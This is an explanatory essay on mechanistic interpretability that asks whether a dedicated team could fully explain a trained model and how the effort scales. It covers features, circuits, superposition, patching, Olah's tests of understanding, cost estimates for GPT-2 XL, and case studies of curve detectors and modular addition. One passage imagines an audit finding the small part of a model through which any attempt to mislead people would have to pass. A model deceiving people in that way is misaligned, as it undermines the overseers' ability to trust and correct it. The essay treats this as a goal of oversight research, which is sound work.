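# Could a dedicated team explain a trained AI model, and how does interpretability work scale with effort?

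## What would it mean to explain a trained model?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Someone who writes a conventional program chooses its steps, so a colleague can read the code and work out why the program did what it did. The developers of a modern AI model design only the training process, and the model's abilities emerge from that process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. Some researchers regard this as a shortage of labour and think that enough people working on one model for long enough could explain it. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on what counts as an explanation.

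### What training produces

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The result of training is a file of these numbers, billions of them for a large language model.

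The basic computing unit is the neuron. A neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a parameter called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. With inputs of 3 and 1, and weights of 2 and −1, the output is 5. The output, called the neuron's activation, depends on the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones.

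Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers who study language models usually count these lists as activations too.

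Anyone who has a trained model's file can look up every weight and record every activation on any input, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain, but these records don't explain the model. Chris Olah, who has led interpretability teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote *Interpretability* for a 2021 call for research proposals by the funder Open Philanthropy. It compares a model's parameters to the assembly instructions of a complex program, the low-level commands that a processor executes. A person with a complete listing of those instructions could replay any run of the program by hand and get the right answer, and still not know what the program does or how it would behave in a new situation. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decision-making if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve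 a practical end such as controlling it more precisely.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, in one neuron or across many. Olah's talk on image models, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives car detectors, curve detectors and floppy-ear detectors as examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a neuron's activation both track the property and affect the model's output accordingly. For example, a neuron whose activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere counts as a neuron for blue only if raising or lowering its activation also pushes the output towards or away from blue things. They require this effect because an activation can track a property that the rest of the network never uses.

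Features connect through weights, and a circuit is a connected set of features that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, describes an image model in which wheel and window detectors feed a car detector, and detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed a dog-head detector.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so explaining a model is not just a long job of labelling each neuron with one feature. Olah illustrates the problem with an imaginary audit for bias. An auditor who found that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron would have evidence of bias, but could conclude very little from a "wheel/female/tree" neuron that excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron.

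The leading account of why this happens is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features, dog, cat and giraffe. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a commentary on that paper, uses these animals as examples of things that seldom appear in the same picture. The network can store each animal as a direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When a dog appears alone, reading along the dog direction gives 1, and reading along each of the others gives −0.5. A function that sets negatives to zero removes these false readings. When a dog and a cat appear together, each reads only 0.5. *Toy Models* calls this loss interference, and it does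 little harm if the features rarely occur together. Storing the animals this way also makes both numbers polysemantic, since each changes in response to more than one animal. In large language models superposition remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers usually test a guess about a feature or a circuit by interfering with the model while it runs. In an ablation, they overwrite some activations with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and see how the output changes. This test is imprecise because activations can carry several pieces of information at once. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations encode that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the statement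 concerns a location. An ablation can spoil the answer by removing any of these, and the researcher cannot tell which removal was responsible.

Patching replaces activations with those from another input, so the researcher chooses what changes. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites a chosen set of activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift points to the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would instead locate the parts that deal with language. The researcher repeats this for each layer or component of interest. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets users patch activations by dragging them.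 In their example, the user drags the activation at "Tower" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into the same layer of a run about the Colosseum, and the model answers "Paris".

What patching shows depends on the direction of copying. Copying activations from an intact run into a run on an altered prompt shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way shows what is necessary to keep it. Suppose component C needs both A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but spoiling A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring one restores the behaviour and spoiling one has no effect, so a researcher who only spoils components one at a time will miss both. Real models do contain such backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used to get it.

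### Faithfulness and coverage

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a paper about a language model designed as a testbed for interpretability, measures it with ratios of probabilities. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives the next token "eat" a probability of 0.98. The researchers pick out a circuit of neurons, set every other neuron to zero, and divide the new probability of "eat" by 0.98 to get the faithfulness score. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also zero the circuit and leave the rest, in which case a perfect circuit scores 0 because nothing outside it can produce the answer.

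*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from the stronger explanatory faithfulness, where the internal steps match as well. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on thirty networks trained to track whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd or even. All thirty reach 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carries the answer, according to a patching test with a 90% success threshold, has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation that only reproduced the answers would fit all thirty equally well, so we couldn't use it to identify the mechanism in any one of them.

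Coverage is the share of a model, or of its behaviour, that an explanation accounts for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats coverage as a statistical requirement that an explanation stay useful beyond the few examples on which researchers found it. Researchers can also measure coverage in neurons or parameters. A highly faithful explanation can still have low coverage, since a flawless account of one neuron covers almost none of the model.

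### Three levels of explanation

The narrowest question is why a model produced one output on one input. For a language model, the output is usually one token. The circuit for "eat" is an explanation at this level, and so is an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. To check that the "eat" result was not a fluke, *Sparse Transformer* extracted circuits for 15 more prompts. Fourteen reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median of 12. This is encouraging, but each prompt needed its own search, and a reader who has studied all of these circuits may have to start afresh on the next prompt. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, such as a long argument, is even harder to explain, and Barez and colleagues say that most current methods do not summarise it.

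A broader question is how one kind of behaviour works in general. Language models are good at continuing repeated patterns. After A B C A B, they predict C, whatever the letters stand for. In a small two-layer model, researchers traced this to two attention heads. One copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. The other, working from the latest B, finds that position and makes the model more likely to predict the token there, which is C. This explanation also holds for sequences nobody has tried, which a collection of single-prompt circuits can't guarantee. In larger models the mechanism is more complicated. Researchers also have to choose a set of prompts to represent the behaviour, and the circuits they find tend to be partial, usually accounting for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, according to Barez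 and colleagues.

At both of these levels, somebody has to choose beforehand which output or behaviour to explain. This is why Olah is interested in the third level, the whole model. He argues that testing and feedback can deal with the safety problems developers anticipate, but that engineers catch many unanticipated faults in ordinary software by reading the code. To do the same for a network, they would need an explanation of all of it.

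### Olah's tests of full understanding

Olah offered three ways to decide whether a team had completely reverse engineered a network. He illustrated one of them with a single connection in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the same example can show how the three differ. The connection runs from neuron 373, which detects wheels, to neuron 447 in a later layer, which detects cars. The network applies each detector all over the image, so the connection is a small grid of weights, one for each place where a wheel might lie relative to the spot being examined. Olah argues that these weights must be positive at the bottom of the grid and not elsewhere, because cars have wheels at the bottom. Suppose the grid is three by three, with 1 in each cell of the bottom row and 0 in the others. If the wheel detector has an activation of 4 at a position below the centre, it adds 4 to the car detector's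 total. The same activation above the centre adds nothing.

One test of an explanation is whether the team has a theory of what every neuron (or every feature, if neurons are the wrong unit) does and can prove it layer by layer. For example, the team assumes that neuron 373 detects wheels and that the other inputs to neuron 447 detect what the theory says they do. It then shows that the weights combine these inputs into a car detector. "447 detects cars" then becomes a premise for the next layer, and the argument continues to the output like a proof by induction. Olah saw an advantage in this approach because the same procedure could verify certain safety claims.

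Another test is whether a theory accounts for every parameter. "Cars have wheels at the bottom" accounts for the pattern in the grid, but only after the fact, and people can usually find a story for a pattern they have already seen. Ideally, Olah would want the theory to predict weights nobody has looked at, or the effects of changing weights. He admitted that both are awkward, because it is hard to develop a theory without looking at the weights, and the effects of changing them often don't follow simply from even a full understanding of the circuit.

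The remaining test is to rewrite the network by hand from the theory alone, which requires the theory to be precise. A team that knows wheels belong at the bottom of a car can work out which weights should be positive, but not how large they should be relative to the weights from windows, and the rebuilt car detector has to get that balance right.

All three tests apply to parts of a model as well as to the whole. Olah estimated in 2021 that researchers had roughly met the tests for curve-detecting circuits and had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1 by neuron count, but did not fully understand any non-trivial network. He added that even complete success on one network would fall well short of the ultimate aim, a general method for networks of any size.

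### What "effort" measures

The simplest measure of effort is person-hours, the total working time of everyone involved. A person-year is about 1,800 person-hours. *Zoom In* asked what would emerge if researchers spent "thousands of hours" tracing a network's neurons and connections. That is on the order of a few person-years, a modest amount of work for a laboratory.

For a developer with a release date, calendar time may matter more than total effort, and it depends on how many people can usefully work in parallel. If a network had 10,000 neurons and each took three hours to explain, the work would take 30,000 hours, or nearly 17 person-years. Ten people would need about 20 months and a hundred people two months, provided that the work divides cleanly, which it may not. Olah observes that a feature is often easier to understand once one understands the features connected to it, so a team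 that starts everywhere at once loses some of that help. Its members must also agree on what they have found.

Explaining a model also takes a lot of computing, which researchers can sometimes reduce by accepting less accuracy. Testing a model's connections by patching requires a separate run for each one. A mathematical approximation scores all the connections with two forward runs and one backward pass, but it may miss effects that arise only in combination.

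How these quantities change with model size matters more to the labour argument than their value for any one network. In his call for proposals, Olah asked for methods that could plausibly reach complete understanding "with enough human effort", and said that the effort should not grow exponentially with the size of the model or the computation under study.

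## Why might enough human effort be sufficient?

When Olah asked for methods that could succeed "with enough human effort", he took it that some amount of effort would be enough. His reasons are scattered through essays, interviews and comments from 2019 onwards. Put together, they make an argument with five premises:

1. People can read and alter every value inside the model.
2. The model divides into parts that people can study separately.
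3. People can understand each part.
4. Explanations of the parts combine into an explanation of the whole.
5. The total labour does not grow exponentially with the size of the model.

If all five claims are true, explaining a model is a finite job, though perhaps an enormous one. Only the claim about reading and altering values is settled. Researchers have seen the middle three hold in very small networks and in parts of image models, and they assume the same is true of large language models. The claim about labour is a hope supported by a decent theoretical argument.

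### Where the argument came from

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote the earliest full account of why enough effort might be sufficient in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), while Olah was at OpenAI. Olah commented that the post described his views pretty accurately. Hubinger wrote that Olah, unlike many people in AI safety, believed very strong interpretability was possible. Olah wanted to turn a trained network into code that people can read, the reverse of what a compiler does when it turns source code into instructions for a processor. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which runs to tens of millions of lines, but he thought people could produce it if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

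The kernel is too big for one person to know in full, but a large group can understand it because each developer can work on a portion. However, the comparison understates the difficulty of understanding neural networks. People wrote the kernel, so anyone who reverse engineers the compiled version knows that a readable version once existed, whereas a network never had any source code. Olah made this point himself in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, where he also said that any interesting real network is "probably harder" to reverse engineer than the kernel. He placed the task somewhere between trivial and impossible, and complained that people tend to talk as if those were the only choices.

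Wei Dai, a commenter on Hubinger's post, asked what it would mean for such code to be faithful, given that networks work with continuous numbers and ordinary programs mostly don't. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered that replacing the original network with the readable version should not affect its final accuracy. The team could round weights up or down and delete those that made no difference, but an approximation of the network would not be enough. For the labour argument to hold, the team's code would have to meet this demanding standard.

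By 2021 the obvious worry was scale. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an 80,000 Hours interview from that year, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. The models were more than a million times larger. Olah is the main source of the argument that enough human effort might be sufficient, but he treated sheer labour as one of several ways to close this gap. Researchers might simply extend the existing method, which he called more plausible than people might think, though it wasn't the option he would bet on most. They might find larger structures in the network and look closely only at the worrying ones. AI systems might do some of the analysis, which he regarded as a fallback. Or, if the stakes were high enough, society might put 1,000 people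 to work on systematic audits.

Quintin Pope's *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021) argues from brain research instead. Pope asks the reader to imagine researchers studying alien AIs with 1960s technology. They cannot copy or pause the AIs, and they can put at most ten electrodes into each, all much larger than the circuits they probe. James Olds and Peter Milner worked under similar restrictions when they discovered in 1953 that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward, and Robert Heath showed similar results in humans in 1963. This is more than one would expect them to learn, judging by the slow progress on artificial networks. Since evolution made no effort to produce interpretable brains, Pope concludes that designs which are both capable and interpretable must be fairly easy to find. He adds that AI researchers had put roughly zero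 effort into making their best models interpretable.

Pope's examples support a weaker conclusion than the labour argument needs. Olds and Milner learned where to apply a current and what the rat would do. Pope's definition of interpretability includes this sort of useful influence, but it does not explain how the stimulated region computes anything. He also mostly proposes training future models differently, for example with sparser connections between neurons, and does not claim that more people could fully explain the existing ones.

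Neuroscience can be used as evidence against the argument that enough human effort would be sufficient. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah concedes that countless brilliant neuroscientists have only started to understand the brain after decades of research, but replies that they have far worse access to the brain than interpretability researchers have to neural networks.

### What researchers have observed and what they assume

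Olah is right about access. A researcher can look up any weight or activation and come back later to find the same neurons unchanged, and a colleague elsewhere can study the identical network, which is impossible with a brain. Researchers can alter the values just as easily. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes experiments in which researchers removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and made a game-playing agent blind to one enemy while leaving its other skills intact. All of this requires the model's file, so outsiders cannot do it when a company keeps the file private.

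Access to the values is useful only if the model breaks into pieces that make sense one at a time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares activations to computer memory. A running program's memory is a long row of bits, and someone reverse engineering the program has to work out which bits form one variable before asking what that variable represents. This is usually feasible because most bytes hold a single thing. Neurons that respond to one feature are just as convenient, but polysemantic neurons are more like memory in which neighbouring bits are unrelated. Olah thinks mechanistic interpretability depends on finding some way to split activations into pieces that can be understood separately.

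For language models, this was still an assumption when Olah gave his talk in early 2023. He said that researchers did not have access to the units they wanted to understand, because the features were probably in superposition, and that this worried him more than the size of the models. Superposition seems to be a bigger problem in language models than in image models. It causes the least interference when features are rarely active, and a given person's name may appear only once in many millions of tokens, while almost every photograph contains edges. Researchers have since developed tools for separating overlapping features, but they still disagree about whether the results are the model's own units.

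People also have to understand the pieces. Olah argues in his call for proposals that if researchers keep explaining features in one network, and humans can understand every feature, the researchers will eventually finish. He admitted that the assumption about humans was "doing a lot of work". One encouraging case is a family of neurons in image models that his team could not understand at first. These neurons respond when there is fine, busy detail on one side of a spot and smooth colour on the other, which is common at the edges of objects, such as where a plain object stands in front of a busy background. The concept was new to the researchers, but they found it very simple once they had it.

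Olah also had a theory, which Hubinger reports as a curve, of how well this premise would hold as models improved. Very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form proper concepts and form muddled ones instead. Stronger models form crisper concepts, and Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier. He expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached roughly human performance, after which their concepts would remain crisp but become alien to people. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program stronger than any human player, Olah guessed that people could still understand its abstractions, but that this would take more effort as they became stranger.

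Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post after the first work on circuits had appeared, found the evidence for this theory weak. He wrote that image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to be confident without knowing how a network constructs them. He also argued that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to recover. Neuroscientists, for example, struggle to find human concepts in neural wiring, even though other people grasp many of them at once. The only good answer I find in the optimists' work is that network researchers have better access to networks than neuroscientists have to brains. More recently, in work on the philosophy of the field, Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which they argue must be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed.

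Olah thinks that combining the parts would be almost automatic given a good set of features. Each parameter would connect two features that people already understood, so they could read it on its own, and the whole network would be a very long list of such connections. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested something like this on tiny networks with a single hidden layer, trained to combine two elements of a finite group. Adding hours on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, is a familiar example of such a task. They turned their explanation into a compact mathematical proof about the model's performance, and the proof worked for a large fraction of the networks they trained, so in those cases the parts did combine into an explanation of the whole network. However, they also found structure that earlier published explanations of similar networks had missed. If experts can overlook structure in networks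 this small, it would be rash to assume that they will notice what is missing from an explanation of a large model.

The remaining premise is about how quickly the effort grows. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10<sup>47</sup> different prompts of ten tokens, and each additional token multiplies that number by another 50,000, so nobody could explain the model by going through its prompts. Programs also have too many possible inputs to check one by one, and Olah points out that programmers avoid this problem by reading the code, which has a fixed length and covers every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of everything it does. There may be several hundred billion of them, but the number doesn't increase when the prompts get longer, so understanding a network need not take exponential effort. This doesn't settle how quickly the effort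 does grow, because the parts interact and a description twice as long may take more than twice as long to understand.

### Why later parts might take less time

Explaining a network may take less effort than a simple count of its neurons would suggest, partly because each explained part constrains the possible explanations of its neighbours. In an image model, the connection between two unstudied neurons is a grid of weights that almost any explanation would fit. Suppose researchers establish that the earlier neuron detects a dog's head facing right. The weights now show that it excites the later neuron when the head is in one particular position. The later neuron is therefore very likely to detect something that has a dog's head in that position, and further tests show that it responds to a head joined to a neck. That neuron in turn helps to explain the ones it feeds. Olah calls such neurons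 footholds. According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, he and his collaborators shared thousands of them in InceptionV1 by 2021, and he found that they made the network massively easier to explore.

Compounding has limits, because a wrong explanation of one part misleads people about its neighbours, and such mistakes are easy to make. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah describes layers that contain detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes but do not yet have one for the whole head. A researcher who searches such a layer for a dog-head signal will find one, because the separate detectors together predict a head very well. Researchers also tend to explain the easy parts first. The clear, single-feature neurons found in language models mostly respond to very common things, such as frequent combinations of words, so the unexplained parts are likely to be rarer and more tangled.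 The time per part could therefore rise, even though each new part has more explained neighbours than the last.

The other claim is that regularities in a model reduce the work of explaining it. Image models contain many copies of the same feature in different orientations. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, showed that the weights between these copies are symmetric too, although nobody designed them to be. When the features rotate, the weights rotate with them, a property called equivariance. Suppose one layer has curve detectors in ten orientations, and each connects to ten curve detectors in the next layer, making 100 connections. If the weight depends only on the angle between the two curves, researchers need to understand only ten connections, because the other 90 are rotated copies. Olah and colleagues estimate that equivariance simplifies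 early vision by up to about 50 times.

By design, image models also apply each detector at every position in the image with the same weights, so researchers need to study it only once. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* estimates that this reduces the number of neurons to study in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, whereas early vision in InceptionV1, generously defined, has about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for a small team to look at every one.

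Whether language models have regularities of comparable value is an open question. Olah hopes that their features form families. A model with millions of features would then be like a large database, whose structure lets people understand it without reading every entry. He cites neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. If such neurons existed for 1,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, someone who understood the pattern could account for all 20,000 with one rule, after checking some examples. He warns that nearly everything in the essay is extremely speculative, and says that superposition has made structures of this kind much harder to find in language models. Newer evidence still comes mainly from images. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) found in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* that a single matrix could explain how activations change when an image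 rotates, but the images were synthetic, and rotation has no meaningful equivalent for sentences.

### An illustrative cost for GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each, which makes 307,200 neurons. The times in the following calculation are invented, and serve only to show how the cost behaves. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of parts, *N*, by the hours needed for each part, *h*:

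cost = *N* × *h*

At one hour per neuron, the job takes 307,200 hours, or about 171 person-years, which is 57 people working for three years. At ten minutes per neuron, it takes 51,200 hours, or about 28 person-years. A large company could pay for either amount of work.

Compounding and regularities would reduce the work. If the time per neuron fell steadily from an hour to ten minutes, the average would be 35 minutes and the total about 100 person-years. A fiftyfold simplification, if language models allowed one, would reduce the 171 person-years to less than three and a half. Superposition would increase the work because it means the team should count features instead of neurons. If GPT-2 XL had ten features for every neuron, and each feature took an hour, the total would be about 1,700 person-years.

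The formula also leaves out most of what would turn a list of labels into an explanation. It has no term for the connections between parts or for checking. A fuller version would be:

cost = (*N* × *h*) + (*M* × *c*) + *K*

Here *M* is the number of connections that matter, *c* is the hours needed for each connection, and *K* is the time spent on checking. Suppose that each neuron has ten important connections and that each connection takes five minutes. That adds 256,000 hours, or 142 person-years. If a second person then spends half an hour checking the explanation of each neuron, that adds another 85 person-years and brings the total from 171 to 398. Cutting the time for each neuron itself from an hour to ten minutes would then lower the total by only about a third, to 256 person-years.

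Even this estimate leaves out GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads and the work needed to show that all the separate explanations together reproduce what the model does.

### From possible in principle to possible in time

If all five premises are true, some amount of labour would explain a given model, but it may be more than any real team could supply while the explanation was still useful. GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, and Olah notes that large language models have millions of neurons. Spending one hour on each of 10 million neurons would take about 5,600 person-years, not counting time for studying connections or checking the work. The 1,000 auditors that Olah imagined would need more than five years. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times, and few people would still use it, so the explanation would be of little use unless most of the findings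 applied to the model's successors.

More auditors might help. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin asked why society shouldn't employ 10,000 or even 100,000 people if neural networks became a large part of the economy. Olah pointed to the number of people who already work on internet security. But so many people would have to start on most of the network at once, so they would lose much of the effort that compounding would save.

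A team could also try to explain only part of a model. Olah's call for proposals includes a hypothetical success story in which researchers find that 0.1% of a model handles all its social reasoning, so any attempt to mislead people would have to show up there. In a model with 10 million neurons, that part would contain 10,000 neurons, which would take less than six person-years to explain at one hour each. But to rely on this result, the researchers would need good reason to think that nothing outside that part could do the same job, and they couldn't establish this by studying that part alone. They would also have explained only a small part of the model, whereas the labour argument is about explaining all of it.

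Several people who are hopeful about interpretability see time as the main difficulty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the field has a real chance of success, but that AI is further ahead and advancing very quickly, so interpretability must move fast to mature "in time to matter". Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* is confident that researchers can build the necessary tools. It sees timing as the real question, and expects the tools to be ready before superintelligent models are in wide use. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. *Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay sympathetic to the goal, calls an exact understanding of a network's internals a very strong aspiration that researchers are nowhere near achieving.

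Olah answered doubts about tractability by pointing to past progress. In his comments on Hubinger's post, he wrote that many people in 2013 thought it was impossible to really understand vision models, and that nobody expected the progress that followed. He granted that the work might still stall with more powerful systems. This history is a fair reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, but to judge whether a team could finish in time, we would also need to know how many people and years that progress took.

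## How much did teams explain by hand?

The fullest record of interpreting a model by hand is for InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and a few colleagues studied from 2018 to 2021. Olah began by tracing individual neurons back through their weights. Gabriel Goh extended the work, Nick Cammarata then studied larger circuits, and Ludwig Schubert analysed neurons that respond to image patches with fine detail on one side and smooth colour on the other. The group published its findings from March 2020 in a series of articles called the Circuits thread. By January 2021 the thread's public discussion channel had more than 600 members, but the articles on curve detectors credit nearly all the research to four people.

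*Zoom In*, which opened the series, mentions that the team had already spent "thousands of hours" studying individual neurons. In 2021, Olah counted 30% of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 distinct neurons as reverse engineered, or about 3,000. If "thousands" means between 3,000 and 9,000, the team spent an average of one to three hours on each of these neurons, or roughly two to five person-years in total. This is a guess, because "thousands" is vague, and it leaves out any work done between *Zoom In* and Olah's count.

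A few hours is enough to get a basic idea of what most neurons do. Within seconds, the team's software could show the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly and an artificial image designed to activate it as much as possible. Being sure takes much longer, as the team found with ten neurons that detect curves.

### Reading and rebuilding the curve circuit

The ten neurons are in one of the network's early layers. They respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Before asking how the neurons work, the team had to establish that they detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) presents the evidence. When the team generated images to activate a neuron, they got curves every time, even when they set the procedure to vary the images. They also drew thousands of artificial curves and angles, and rotated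 photographs to check that as one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose.

In one experiment, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron he was studying. After hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether faint curves were real. The images that activated the neuron most strongly were overwhelmingly curves, but strong activations are rare. Over the whole dataset, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's output. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images, and further checks showed that many images he had not labelled as curves did contain subtle ones.

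The team then read the weights. An earlier layer contains cruder curve detectors, and each connects to each of the ten neurons through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the crude detector and the later neuron respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. Suppose, to simplify, that five of the 25 weights form an arc and equal 1, and the rest equal 0. If a smooth curve along the arc gives the crude detector an activation of 2 in all five places, it adds 10 to the later neuron's total. A fragment that touches only one of those places adds 2. The crude detector for the opposite orientation connects through negative weights, so a curve that bends the opposite way lowers the total.

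This explains one step, and the team explained the earlier layers in the same way. Rohin Shah summarises the whole circuit in his *Alignment Newsletter*. The network starts with filters that detect edges at particular angles and combines them into rough lines. It uses these to build better lines and the crude curves, then combines those into the final curve detectors. At every stage, the weights detect pieces that lie along the shape being built. Because of equivariance, the team had to work out only one of the ten orientations in detail.

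Finally, the team rebuilt the circuit, which was one of Olah's tests of understanding. Olah chose the weights of a new network by hand, and Cammarata expanded it for publication. Shah says the weights were set without looking at the original network. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the two on artificial curves and finds that the handmade neurons approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations. But the handmade neurons failed when colour and texture changed, which hardly affects the originals. *Zoom In* also notes that the original circuit has many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand. So the team understood the main idea of a circuit with "about 50,000 parameters", but could not account for every parameter in it.

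Cammarata and colleagues first expected the curve family to take a week. It took months, and they concluded that a complete investigation would fill a book. If "months" means two people working full time for three months, that is 900 hours, or 90 hours per neuron, at least thirty times the rate for the network as a whole. Some of this time went into developing techniques that also work on other neurons, including artificial stimuli and circuit editing.

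Even so, the team missed some curve detectors. They had noticed two large gaps in the orientations their ten neurons covered, and thought that neurons responding to two different curves helped to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found additional curve detectors in those gaps by using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. Nobody had been able to see these detectors by examining single neurons, as the original team did, so more hours of the same work probably would not have revealed them.

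The same problem affects the 30% figure, since it counts neurons. The problem gets worse deeper in the network. InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature in the next layer over several neurons that mostly detect parts of dogs. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and researchers cannot examine these separately.

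### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) went further on a much smaller problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they say they fully reverse engineered the algorithm their networks had learned. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in modern language models, to add two numbers modulo a fixed number. In the best-known case, that number is 113, so sums wrap around like hours on a 113-hour clock. This gives only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check every one.

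The network represents each number as a rotation. A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are 0 and −1 for the 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for the 5. It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

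sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The first gives (0 × −0.87) − (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the second gives (−1 × −0.87) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.87. The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The network doesn't have to calculate 14 and subtract 12, because 14 and 2 are at the same position on the clock.

To choose an answer, the network compares this angle with the angle of every hour and scores each hour by the cosine of the difference. The correct answer, 2, scores 1. The hours on either side score 0.87, and 8, directly opposite, scores −1. On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours are only about three degrees away and score 0.998, which is too close to the correct answer's score. The network therefore does the same calculation at several frequencies, as if it had several clocks whose hands turn by different amounts for each hour. Suppose our 12-hour example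 had a second clock whose hand turned 150 degrees per hour. The correct answer would still score 1, but its neighbours would score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other hour.

Nanda and colleagues found this pattern in the weights and activations, then tested it by rewriting the activations as sums of waves and removing particular frequencies. If the explanation is right, removing one of the few frequencies the network uses should make its answers worse, while removing the others should do little harm. They report that these ablations confirmed the algorithm.

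The explanation also helped researchers understand grokking, in which networks like these memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, then much later suddenly start getting the new ones right. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. It had been growing gradually before the sudden improvement, which came when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with it. An explanation that reveals something new about how a model developed is more convincing than one that only redescribes its outputs.

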